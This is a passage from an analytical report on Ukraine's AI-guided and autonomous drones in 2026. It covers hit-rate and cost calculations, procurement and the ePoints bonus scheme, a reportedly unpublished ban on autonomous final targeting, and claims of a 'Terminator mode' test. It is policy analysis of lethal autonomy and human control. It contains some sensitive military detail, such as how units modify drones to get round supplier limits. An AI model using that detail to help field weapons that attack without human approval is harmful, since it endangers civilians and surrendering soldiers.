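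Commanders have military reasons to avoid these errors, even if they care nothing for diplomatic promises. A drone that hits a decoy is wasted, and one that hits a friendly vehicle can kill the commander's own soldiers. 24 Kanal's *Автономність без контролю* (2026) reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's unmanned forces, has warned of the danger of losing control over military AI. Danylo Tsvok, head of the Defence Ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press that the aim was battlefield efficiency, not "100% autonomy" (NDTV, *Ukraine Bets On Battlefield AI As The Race For Weapons Autonomy Intensifies*). As of September 2026, the technology still could not fully replace the operator, according to UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*.

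This self-interest probably protects human control better than any statement in Geneva, but only while the software makes mistakes that hurt the army using it. As recognition improves, those mistakes become less common. On a road far behind Russian lines, a drone has no Ukrainian vehicles to hit by accident, so the commander has less reason to insist on a pilot. Civilians on that road are still at risk, and only the law and whatever rules the government enforces require the commander to take that risk into account.

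### Hit rates and the cost of a hit

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. CSIS puts the rate at 70 to 80 per cent for drones with guidance on the final approach. A crew that needed eight or nine drones for one target would need one or two with that guidance.

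These figures come from interviews, not a controlled trial. A "hit" means the drone struck within a reasonable distance of the aiming point, so a tank may survive it. The guided hit rate may also leave out drones that never reached the target area. The manufacturer who called the technology "raw" in 2025 also said that crews struggled to get quadcopters within range of a target, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

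Newer evidence on attacks against ground targets points the same way but includes few rates. In 2025, a pilot near Kharkiv with the call sign Mex said he could not have hit an apparent tank about 20 kilometres away without AI guidance (The Gaze, *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that such drones could not yet hit moving trucks. By spring 2026, fixed-wing drones with AI guidance were relentlessly striking Russian supply convoys, according to Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026).

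A worked example shows why armies want the modules. Suppose a drone costs $1,000 and a module $100, roughly in line with RBC-Ukraine's statement that the module costs less than a tenth as much as a typical drone. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of drones needed per hit is one divided by that chance. The table uses the midpoint of each CSIS range.

| Pilot and guidance | Chance of a hit | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
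|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot, no guidance | 12.5% | 8 | $8,000 |
| Highly skilled pilot, no guidance | 40% | 2.5 | $2,500 |
| Any pilot, with guidance | 75% | 1.3 | about $1,470 |

For a typical pilot, guidance cuts the cost of a hit by more than four-fifths. The saving is smaller for an expert, but an army short of people has few experts, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in between 30 minutes and a day. The module would pay for itself if it raised the typical pilot's hit rate from 12.5 per cent to 13.75 per cent, so the army would have good reason to buy it even if manufacturers had badly exaggerated the improvement.

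The calculation favours terminal guidance, in which a person still chooses the target, much more than it favours removing that person. Most of the gain in hit rate comes from the drone finishing its dive after the link fails, and a drone that chooses the wrong target lowers the hit rate again. Letting a drone search for targets without a link is attractive mainly when the pilot cannot get a usable picture to begin with, or when the army has more drones than people to fly them.

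### How common each kind of guidance is

Nobody has published a full breakdown of the drones used in 2026, and the best figures are for fibre-optic drones. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put them at 32 per cent of the drones Ukraine was using in April and 24 per cent of Russia's, but did not explain how it arrived at the numbers. The National Guard's figure of 70 per cent covers one force and dates from several months later.

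Terminal guidance has spread quickly from almost nothing. About 0.5 per cent of the drones that Ukraine bought in 2024 had it, though the CSIS researcher Bondar warned that the real total might be much higher (Breaking Defense, 2025). Bondar estimated that the army wanted guidance on at least half of its 2025 purchases. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still found that neither army was using AI-powered drones at scale. Axe dates the wide adoption of guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. In August 2026 ZN.ua's *Понад 70 систем із ШІ* reported that Ukrainian troops were using more than 70 AI systems and that the Defence Ministry wanted computer vision and AI on every front-line drone. The number of systems doesn't show how many drones carry them, so the share in 2026 could be well below or above half.

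There are no figures on how many drones rely on the pilot to mark the target and how many have software that proposes one, and a single module may do both. Only isolated reports describe drones searching for targets without a link to the pilot, and The Cipher Brief calls full autonomy rare. Most Ukrainian drone attacks in 2026 therefore probably still began with a person choosing or approving a particular target, though it is much less certain how carefully that person looked at it.

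### Interceptor drones

Ukraine has gone furthest in automating attacks on other drones. Russia launched 2,500 long-range drones between 11 and 17 May 2026, an average of about 15 an hour, though they tend to arrive in waves. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types by May 2026.

Many of the targets are Shaheds, propeller-driven attack drones of Iranian design. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026) reports that developers trained the P1-Sun Long interceptor's terminal guidance on more than 10,000 videos of earlier Shahed interceptions. UNITED24 Media credits interceptors with nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills, and gives success rates as high as 95 per cent for those with AI assistance. That top rate is a best case, probably against slow and familiar targets.

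Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Ukraine then shot down a smaller share of incoming drones. By late September it was stopping 55 per cent of the jet-powered ones with a combination of interceptors, aircraft and other air defences, according to Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*. Faster drones also leave less time for a person to approve the shot.

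The Octopus interceptor needs no such approval. The Cipher Brief defends this by arguing that waiting for a person during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting the machine fire under set rules. The argument is persuasive for a target like the Shahed, which has nobody aboard, cannot surrender and will probably kill someone if the defenders hesitate. A Shahed is also easier to recognise against the sky than a soldier is among trees and houses, and Ukraine has closed its airspace to airliners. The remaining dangers are that an interceptor hits a friendly aircraft or brings wreckage down on a town.

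Almost none of this applies to drones that hunt people. Someone who looks like an infantryman may be wounded, surrendering or a civilian, and a crew that holds fire can usually try again later. The government can therefore exempt interceptors and still keep a strict rule for attacks on people, provided it writes the distinction down. According to UNITED24 Media, the Defence Ministry's rules require a person to verify the target even in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with The Cipher Brief's description of Octopus.

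## What Ukraine's drone purchases show about human control

To enforce a rule that a person must verify each target, Ukraine's Defence Ministry could refuse to register or buy any weapon that can attack without human approval. Nothing in the ministry's public descriptions of its procedures suggests that it does this, but outsiders cannot read most of the contracts.

### From the developer to the unit

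Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers when the full-scale invasion began and more than 500 by 2026, according to the defence ministry's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. Brave1, the government's defence innovation cluster, helps the ministry test the manufacturers' products and runs an online market where military units can order them.

A manufacturer normally starts by applying for codification, in which the ministry registers a product as a standard item of military supply. The ministry's guide for manufacturers, *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*, gives a timeframe of 10 days once the paperwork is complete. The guide lists the regulations that apply but does not mention human approval of attacks or the legal review of new weapons.

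The ministry codifies guidance modules separately from the drones that carry them, according to CSIS. In June 2025 the manufacturer TAF Drones announced that the ministry had codified a module that takes over when the link fails and, in the company's words, strikes "Alone. Without you" (Kyiv Post). The Fourth Law's module followed that September, after the National Defence University issued a joint test certificate, according to Mezha's *Ukrainian developer of AI solutions for FPV drones codified its products*.

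The cabinet relaxed codification on 2 March 2026, according to *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* (2026), a note by the law firm Sayenko Kharenko. Until then, a state customer had to confirm that it needed the product and approve its technical specifications. Manufacturers now approve their own specifications, and for unmanned systems their own quality certificate is enough for a sale. The Ministry of Defence said the change would get new weapons to the front faster and help halt the Russian advance, so the war probably prompted it. There is no sign that codification ever included a check on human control, but the government gave up a stage at which officials could have added one.

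Units get drones in several ways. For central purchases, officials have used combat data since March 2026 to rank drones by performance. The General Staff uses the ranking and units' requests to decide which types to buy and how many, and the Defence Procurement Agency signs the contracts. Units can also spend budget money on a state marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, which delivers items in stock in nine days on average, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). They can also spend points earned for confirmed hits. Since August 2025, units have also been able to use these points to buy first-person-view drones that the ministry has not codified, provided the procurement agency has vetted the manufacturer, according to dev.ua's *e-points 2.0*. Foreign governments also supply drones as aid.

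Ukraine may still check for human control out of public view. A treaty requires it to review new weapons, and the General Staff writes technical requirements for some closed tenders, which could include human approval. But the safeguards that officials publicise are about money. The anti-corruption agency, NACP, welcomed the new purchasing rules as protection against biased decisions, lobbying for particular models and waste.

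### A test of AI guidance

In September 2026 the ministry and Brave1 published the criteria for a test of AI guidance, which show most clearly what the ministry wants from the technology. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if its drone hit the vehicle in two of three attempts. Six of the seven companies passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

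The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* adds that a human still makes the decision to strike. But the published test criteria did not require the drone to wait for approval, to let the pilot call off the dive or to distinguish the target from a civilian vehicle. The account also does not specify whether the pilot or the software selected the target. If the pilot did, the drones were semi-autonomous under the American definition, even though the ministry described the final attack as "fully autonomous".

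Three attempts are also too few to show how reliable a product is. If each attempt has the same chance of success, a drone that hits three times in four would pass the test about 84 per cent of the time, and one that hits half the time would pass half the time. The fact that six of the seven products passed is therefore consistent with the 70 to 80 per cent success rate that CSIS reported for guided drones, but one or two of the six may be much less reliable.

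### The main purchases

CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon paid the US-German software company Auterion $50 million for 33,000 AI guidance "strike kits" for Ukraine, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion to deliver 33,000 AI drone strike kits to Ukraine*. Auterion said the contract was ten times larger than its previous one and that it would deliver the kits by the end of the year (Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*). The kits cost about $1,500 each on average, at least 15 times the price of The Fourth Law's cheap module, though the contract may also cover support.

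Germany paid for complete drones for Ukraine from the Munich company Helsing. A 2024 deal covered 4,000 HF-1 strike drones, and in February 2025 Breaking Defense reported an order for 6,000 of the newer HX-2, which has a range of up to 100 kilometres. Ukraine's price for the HX-2 is not public. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* reports that the German army's own order of 4,300 cost about €270 million, or about €63,000 each.

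DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) reports how a Ukrainian crew near Pokrovsk said it uses the HX-2. The software can pick out a target by itself, the pilot confirms it, and the drone then flies on autonomously. This puts a human in the loop, although the software still could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed. The drone also saved little labour, since preparing and flying one took four soldiers.

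Ukraine's procurement agency also bought interceptor drones, supplying almost 950 a day in December 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Ministry of Defense of Ukraine Increased Contracting of Interceptor Drones*, or about 29,000 over the month. These figures do not show how many, if any, could attack without a person's approval.

Central spending on drones has grown even faster than the AI contracts reportedly have. In the first half of 2026 the agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias (about $8 billion), twice as much as a year earlier, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). First-person-view drones accounted for the largest share, but the ministry did not say how much of the money bought AI guidance. In September it reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, without giving the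 January figure.

Later allied deals are no more specific about autonomy. In November 2026 the European Commission transferred €1.7 billion to Ukraine for drones, ammunition and air defence (Militarnyi's *EU Provides Ukraine With €1.7 Billion for Drones, Ammunition, and Air Defense* (2026)). Britain and Ukraine agreed that month to produce Ukrainian "middle-strike" and "deep-strike" drones together, according to Ukrinform's *Українські дрони middle strike та deep strike вироблятимуть у Британії* (2026). Those names describe a drone's range and don't specify who chooses its target.

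### Points for confirmed hits

Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, also called ePoints, a unit uploads video of a strike to Delta, the army's battlefield software. After Brave1 staff verify the hit, the unit receives points, which it spends on drones, ground robots or jammers in the Brave1 Market. The procurement agency signs the contract and pays. The unit receives these deliveries in addition to its regular supply.

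Nearly 95 per cent of units that operate drones had joined the scheme by April 2026 and had ordered equipment worth 14 billion hryvnias since January, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026). Brave1's chief, Andrii Hrytseniuk, described the scheme as "The more you destroy, the more you receive" in The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026).

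Officials use the point values to influence which targets crews attack. In autumn 2025 they doubled the points for killing or seriously wounding a soldier, because Russia had pulled its vehicles back and was sending in small groups of infantry. Crews now earn twice as many points for an enemy drone pilot as for an infantryman. The scheme therefore encourages crews to attack people, who are harder for software to judge than vehicles are.

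The public descriptions of the scheme do not mention a bonus for careful human review or a penalty for letting software choose the target. Crews are likely to prefer equipment that produces more confirmed hits, as guidance software often does. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also multiplies the points for "innovative use" of unmanned systems, according to its *Updated e-Points system*. This could reward greater autonomy, but it could equally reward a new way of using a drone that a pilot controls throughout. Central purchasing strengthens the incentive, because the state uses ePoints data to help decide which drones to buy for everyone.

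The need for proof, however, favors keeping a person involved. A claim needs at least two supporting videos, and a drone that attacks without a link cannot send back its own footage. Its crew would need other drones to film the hit, so someone would probably be watching the area. That person could confirm the result but might not be able to stop the attack.

Verifying a strike does little to show whether anyone exercised judgment before it. In March 2026 units recorded more than 151,200 targets hit, or almost 4,900 a day. At two videos per target, reviewers would have had nearly 10,000 clips a day to check. The Washington Post describes one submission in which a Russian soldier raises his hands and starts to run as the drone closes in, then lies motionless in a second video. He may have been trying to surrender or may have panicked, and a fleeing soldier remains a lawful target. Reviewers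 can confirm that the drone hit him without deciding which it was. The ministry also uses the verified footage to train AI models, so any poor decisions in it could influence later software.

### Conditions from allies and suppliers

The American, German, British and EU deals have no publicly known condition requiring a human to approve attacks, though confidential contracts may contain one. Such a condition might change little for guidance kits, since the pilot usually still chooses the target.

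An ally that pays for a weapon does not necessarily control its use. Germany funded the HF-1, but Ukraine's Defence Ministry oversaw the contract, according to Airforce Technology. Gatopoulos and Arhirova report in *The AP Interview* that the British Defence Ministry helps to fund Ukraine's military AI centre. That funding gives Britain a channel for raising concerns, but it does not by itself oblige Ukraine to keep a person in the loop.

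A parliament can attach binding conditions to weapons purchases. When the Bundestag's budget committee approved the German army's order from Helsing and a rival company, it capped purchases at €1 billion per manufacturer and required fresh approval before further spending. The committee can enforce these conditions because it controls the money. A donor could similarly make later deliveries depend on human control, but it would need a way to check how crews used the weapons and would have to be willing to withhold arms from a country under attack.

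Suppliers have also made promises about human control. The German company Quantum Systems told CSIS that it keeps human operators in the loop, but its Vector drones are for reconnaissance and pass target locations to other drones that carry out the strike. The company can therefore keep its promise for the Vector however the Ukrainian army uses those locations.

Helsing's assurance related more directly to the decision to attack. In July 2025 its vice-president of sales, Simon Brünjes, told journalists that the HX-2 had automatic target recognition but that Ukraine would not use it, to avoid hitting civilian places such as kindergartens (Fiorenza, in *Ukraine conflict*). A year later the crew near Pokrovsk said the HX-2 could identify targets itself and that the pilot confirmed them. Either Ukraine changed its mind or Brünjes meant only that Ukraine would not let the software attack without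 confirmation. He was describing a customer's intentions, and nothing in his published remark bound Ukraine to them.

A company could enforce a limit better by leaving a function out of the software it ships. Units can often get round such limits on simple drones because, as Ukrinform's *DM Fedorov* reports, they can buy components with their points and modify the drones themselves. This would be harder with a foreign drone whose software they cannot change.

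### What purchase records can prove

The Helsing contracts show that soldiers may not receive what was ordered. In a presentation from November 2025, German defence officials wrote that the HF-1 and HX-2 were supposed to have guidance for the middle and final parts of the flight and visual target acquisition, but lacked all the AI components these functions needed. About 40 per cent of the HF-1s delivered were still in storage. Kyiv Post, retelling a Bloomberg investigation, adds that Helsing rejected many of the findings and that the German ministry's leadership had not approved the presentation. Helsing (2026) replied that Ukraine had cleared the HX-2 for front-line use and was receiving several hundred a month. If the officials were right, the drones could not guide themselves to a target, and it would be a mistake to count them as autonomous weapons based on the contract.

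The records can also understate autonomy. Public tenders list drones by type, including the 14,125 that the agency contracted for in one week of April 2026, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Over 14,000 drones for the front lines*. If a unit later added a guidance module to one of these drones, the contract would still describe an ordinary quadcopter.

Software can change a weapon's autonomy without new hardware. Helsing's Altra program lets one person manage a group of HX-2s, which leaves that person less time to check each target. Ukraine already updates equipment remotely in its Zvook network, which listens for incoming aircraft and drones. When a new kind of drone appears, the developers spend about a week collecting recordings of it, then update every sensor to recognise it. A drone manufacturer could similarly send an update that removes the wait for a pilot's approval, and purchase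 records would not show the change.

Purchases are good evidence of what the army wants to be able to do. Ukraine and its allies have paid for tens of thousands of drones and kits that can finish an attack after the pilot stops steering, and the ministry wants many more. The public purchase orders for drones that attack ground targets do not show that Ukraine sought drones that choose those targets without approval. An investigator would need the software settings, the flight logs and the orders given to the crew to find out whether crews use the drones that way.

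## Ukraine's rule against autonomous final targeting and the reports of its breach

Since June 2026 several publications have reported that Ukraine's Defence Ministry forbids autonomous final targeting, meaning that a person must verify the target in the last stage of an attack. The ministry does not appear to have published the rule's text, number or date, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is a minister's order, an instruction from the General Staff or a condition that officials pass on to manufacturers by word of mouth.

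### What the rule is supposed to forbid

Most of the reports seem to come from one article in the British magazine New Scientist. Its sources on this point worked in the defence industry, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*. In dev.ua's retelling, the government forbids AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy troops. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) describes a ban on "fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans", which would still let software finish a dive at a soldier whom a pilot had marked. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a ban on AI in the final stage of any interception, without mentioning people. UNITED24 Media, a state-backed outlet, says the ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation altogether.

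Read literally, these wordings permit quite different attacks.

| Rule as reported | Software dives at a vehicle the pilot marked | Software dives at a soldier the pilot marked | Drone picks its own vehicle | Drone picks its own soldier | Interceptor picks its own Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in the final stage against troops | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No fully autonomous final targeting of people | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
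| No AI in the final stage of any interception | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No fully autonomous operation; a person verifies | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The rule cannot be a ban on all AI in the final stage, because in September 2026 the ministry recommended six products built solely to steer the last stretch by software. A ban on all fully autonomous operation would also cover the Octopus interceptor, which The Cipher Brief describes as needing no approval for each shot. A rule about attacks on people best fits what the army buys and uses. But trucks have drivers, so a rule that let software choose trucks and required human judgment only for soldiers on foot would protect fewer people than its wording suggests.

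### A ban without a policy

The UNITED24 Media article that cites the ministry's ban also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher and a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, told Nover in a 2025 interview (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*) that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI because it needed something efficient that could kill Russians. She called this "almost an official position".

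Bondar nevertheless found that every branch of the military wanted a person in the loop because the software made too many mistakes. In one case, it classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but the soldiers who saw the error concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. Bondar added that developers could already put a recognition chip and a navigation chip on one drone and let it attack by itself, but the military did not allow this.

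Ukraine can restrict autonomous targeting without a formal policy like the American directive, which has definitions, a review process and a named official who can waive the review. An internal instruction or a habit of refusing to buy certain weapons could be enough to stop a manufacturer. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, co-owner of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says existing restrictions have held up his project for drones that choose their own targets, dev.ua reports. He has little reason to invent a ban on a weapon he wants to sell, though he might prefer to blame a ban if the product did not work well enough.

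Some restriction therefore probably exists. The ministry may have issued it after Bondar's interviews, or officers may have been following an unwritten practice that people in the industry later described as a ban. Bondar's account makes the second explanation quite plausible. If it is correct, the restriction depends on the software's error rate and has no separate legal basis to keep it in place when the software improves.

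### The white paper that left defence out

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024) is a consultation draft on civilian AI, though journalists sometimes cite it as Ukraine's policy on military AI. Its opening pages describe it as analytical material and state that it is not a public-policy document under Ukraine's law on law-making. For businesses, it proposes two or three years of voluntary tools, such as codes of conduct and a testing scheme, followed by a law modelled on the EU's AI Act.

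The paper covers weapons in two paragraphs, under a heading stating that the defence sector is not subject to regulation. It disclaims any intention to propose rules for military AI. It argues that a law binding only Ukraine would put the country at a disadvantage against Russia, which would adopt no such law. According to the paper, only international humanitarian law can make armies use AI responsibly, through a new or amended convention with an effective mechanism for overseeing compliance. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, wrote in the foreword that Ukraine "should not limit such AI products" and should introduce more of them to fight the enemy.

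Bondar saw a contradiction in Ukraine promising to comply with international rules on autonomous weapons that do not exist while allowing anyone at home to develop the weapons. The criticism is a little too strong, because the law of armed conflict already binds Ukraine and requires it to review new weapons. But the promise adds no restrictions until states agree on a treaty, which Russia can help to prevent under the CCW's consensus rule.

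The white paper did not create the Defence Ministry's rule, since the digital ministry has no authority over how soldiers use weapons. It doesn't preclude the rule either, because a Defence Ministry order is not the kind of national legislation that the paper rejects. The paper does show that in June 2024 a senior minister stated in writing that he would not restrict military AI. The digital ministry's website still presents the paper as the ministry's approach.

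The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* gives a more reassuring account, in which legal experts and ethicists assess every project at Brave1 for compliance with humanitarian law. These assessments would be a natural place to enforce a rule on human control, but the article gives no criteria and no example of a weapon the experts rejected.

### Written guidance for drone crews

The closest thing to a published rule is *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a booklet that the Swiss humanitarian organisation Geneva Call published for soldiers and commanders. Two of its four authors, though, are lawyers at Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces command, one of whom heads its legal department. The Defence Ministry's legal department advised them.

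The booklet defines an autonomous unmanned system much as the American directive defines an autonomous weapon. Ukrainian military lawyers therefore had a working definition by December 2025, even if the law still had none. The booklet requires "meaningful human control" over the decision to attack with such a system, covering both the choice of target and the moment of the strike. If the system loses its link, it must return, switch off or destroy itself. That requirement would rule out sending a drone to search for targets where the crew expects to have no link to it. It would not affect a drone diving at a tank that a pilot had marked, because the definition does not cover such a drone.

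Other passages are looser. Under them, crews should use autonomous systems only where they know how many civilians are present, can monitor the situation constantly and can step in. Densely populated areas are off limits except when military necessity is unavoidable, such as in defence against an attack. These passages seem to assume that soldiers will use autonomous systems with a human on the loop, which does not fit easily with the demand for control over each choice of target.

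A checklist at the back is stricter. Before launch, the crew confirms that the operator keeps the final decision on the attack. During the mission, it identifies the target again in real time and calls off the strike if in doubt. Afterwards, it keeps the video, the flight data and a record of the commands. No launch may go ahead until the crew has confirmed every item, unless a senior commander decides otherwise. This exception would let a commander waive even the requirement that the operator keep the final decision. The American directive reserves its waiver for the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who is much further from the fighting.

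The booklet is presented as methodological recommendations, so a soldier who ignores it does not disobey an order, though an unlawful attack could still lead to prosecution for a war crime under the criminal code. It is good evidence of what the drone forces' lawyers think the law requires, and its wording is stronger than the American directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

As far as outsiders can judge, Ukraine still had the rule in place in August 2026, when UNITED24 Media described it as current. This conclusion is less certain because the rule's text is unpublished. If the ministry narrowed the rule from all targets to only people on foot, or exempted interceptors, outsiders could not compare the old wording with the new.

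### The "Terminator mode" test

Kokhanovskyy is also the source of the best-known report that Ukrainian forces let drones kill without human approval. He described a test to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and the magazine published the story on 10 June 2026. He said that about two years earlier, Ukrainian forces near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in the Donetsk region, had launched ten quadcopters at Russian positions. The drones were to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched the area for targets.

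The crew had no link to the drones and no video from them. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Pilots later checked the area with ordinary drones and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Little in this description is technically surprising. Covering three to five kilometres in ten minutes requires an average speed of 18 to 30 km/h, which is slow for an attack drone. The makers of the ZIR module were also working towards similar missions at the time. CSIS concluded from dozens of interviews that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in 2024, but a survey of the whole army could easily miss a single secret trial with ten drones.

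The evidence for the deaths is much weaker. Nobody watched the attack, so the crew must have inferred what the drones did from what the pilots found afterwards. Artillery, mines and piloted drones were also killing soldiers and destroying trucks on that part of the front. Video of the same ground shortly before the launch would help rule out those causes, but neither dev.ua nor Tom's Hardware mentions any. They also do not report what happened to the drones that hit nothing.

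No second witness has come forward by name. Tom's Hardware and dev.ua present Kokhanovskyy as a manufacturer and do not say he was at the test, which Kyiv has not confirmed. He had a commercial reason to make his technology sound formidable. But he told the story at his own government's event, where it was awkward to admit that the country's army had let machines choose whom to kill.

The date is also uncertain. "Two years ago" suggests mid-2024, when Russian troops were attacking Chasiv Yar. A Ukrainian retelling on InternetUA places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which fits the fighting around Bakhmut in the summer and autumn of 2023 much better. That article looks like a machine translation, because it calls Chasiv Yar "Hodyn Yar", apparently translating the Russian name, Chasov Yar, whose first word can mean "of hours". The counteroffensive may also be a translation error,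 or Kokhanovskyy may have misdated the test by a year.

Later articles have repeated the claim without adding evidence. *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. UNITED24 Media more accurately treats Kokhanovskyy's statements as the only evidence. According to dev.ua, reports from 2023 already described Ukrainian drones finding and attacking targets by themselves, but those targets were vehicles.

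Ukrainian forces probably tried out drones that searched for targets without a link to an operator. It is not known whether the drones killed anyone, and the lack of a link makes this hard to establish. Small Wars Journal points out that such weapons may leave no operator logs or video, which the drone forces' lawyers want crews to keep.

### Whether the test broke the rule

The test broke the ban only if the ban was already in force, and the reports give no starting date. They describe the ban in the present tense, as it stood in 2026. The ministry may have introduced it after the test, perhaps in response. If the ban came first, the ministry may have approved an exception, or a unit may have gone ahead without permission. No report mentions an investigation or a punishment, which one would expect if the ministry had treated the test as a violation, though it might have kept a disciplinary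 case secret.

According to Kokhanovskyy, the project then stalled, so for about two years the army held back from a weapon that one of its suppliers was eager to develop. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June that he was building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that would need people only at the last step, "for now". If even interceptors still needed a person at that step, the restriction was affecting what engineers designed.

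The law of armed conflict applied to the test regardless of the ministry's rule. That law protects the wounded and anyone trying to surrender, and a drone that really killed everything it saw would kill them too. Kokhanovskyy's phrase may be a salesman's exaggeration, since a recognition model can respond only to the kinds of object its developers trained it to find. But if a drone had targeted a wounded man, this crew could not have intervened.

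### The reported plan against Moscow's airports

A larger plan became public in August 2026. *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports* (Thomas, 2026) relays a report in The Atlantic that Ukraine had prepared to send up to 1,000 AI-guided drones a night towards Moscow. The aim was to ground flights there and so put pressure on people close to the Kremlin. Two anonymous sources said the drones could identify targets despite jamming. Preparations stopped in July, and an official in the Ukrainian president's office denied that the project had ever existed.

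A thousand drones a night would come to 7,000 a week, nearly three times as many as Russia launched at Ukraine in one week of May 2026. No crew could steer each one over such a distance against heavy jamming, so people would have had to make most of their decisions before launch. That alone would not make the drones autonomous weapons, because "identify targets" could mean that software compares the camera picture with stored images of a fuel depot that planners had selected weeks earlier. It could also mean that the drone looks for any parked aircraft, which would carry a very serious risk of error at a civilian airport.

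If the plan was real, it suggests that someone in the government was prepared to consider AI guidance on a scale that would make individual approval impossible during the attack. No drone flew, so the plan is not evidence that Ukraine has used AI this way.

Ukraine counts as having kept its rule for attacks on people and vehicles, with one possible exception of uncertain date. Most attacks reportedly still begin with a person choosing or approving the target, and there is no credible evidence of routine attacks without that step. Whether Ukraine has kept the rule for interceptors depends on the rule's text, which is missing. If the rule covers interceptors and The Cipher Brief describes the Octopus system accurately, the army has reinterpreted the rule by fielding Octopus. If the rule is only about people, it does not apply to Octopus.

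### What officials said at home

At the Kyiv Security Forum in April 2026, Kyrylo Budanov, head of the president's office and former chief of military intelligence, called for drones that could manoeuvre and identify targets independently, according to Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026). A drone can identify a target and still wait for a person's approval, so his remark was compatible with every version of the rule except the one that bans AI from the final stage entirely.

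Later that month Danylo Tsvok, head of the Defence Ministry's new AI centre, told the Associated Press that AI made it possible to automate "parts of the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it (Euromaidan Press, *AI makes it possible to automate parts of kill chain*, 2026). In the interview, which NDTV carried, he said he expected more autonomous interceptors soon and, within three to five years, a network of smart weapons that would help to hold the front line. He justified the effort as a matter of survival. He also denied that Ukraine was aiming for "100% autonomy". This was the closest any of these officials came to promising restraint, but it only describes a goal and does not prohibit anything.

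Fedorov called for more autonomy in drones both as digital minister and later as defence minister. In July 2025, as digital minister, he said he wanted operators to control drones from any city in the country and "eventually implement autonomy". Full autonomy might be years away, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. His immediate concern was Rubicon, a Russian unit that hunts Ukrainian drone crews. As defence minister in 2026, he said that the future of war lay in autonomous systems and that the government had to make drones more autonomous so they could find targets faster and help people make decisions. UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data* reports these remarks alongside a cabinet decision to let companies train models on combat footage.

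Deputy defence minister Valery Churkin spoke more bluntly of creating fully autonomous systems that make their own decisions, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense is betting on creating fully autonomous systems*. CSIS found that Ukrainians often say "autonomous" when they mean "unmanned", but that usage does not as easily explain his reference to making decisions. However, his remark does not specify the decision to attack, and could refer to other decisions, such as choosing a route.

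Other officials at the embassy event where Kokhanovskyy spoke gave the clearest sign that the rule might change. They indicated that the government was talking to defence companies about making the restrictions more flexible, according to Tom's Hardware. The report does not name the officials or describe what the companies had asked for. A narrow change might exempt interceptors and make the text consistent with Octopus, while a broad one might let drones choose among vehicles or soldiers in areas that civilians have left.

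No change had been announced by early December. Fedorov was no longer defence minister by late August, when The Insider called him the former minister, so the talks may have lost their main sponsor. Khmara was defence minister by November, and UNN reported that the government simplified the approval of new weapons again on 25 November. That decision concerned the speed of supply and does not show what Khmara thinks about human control.

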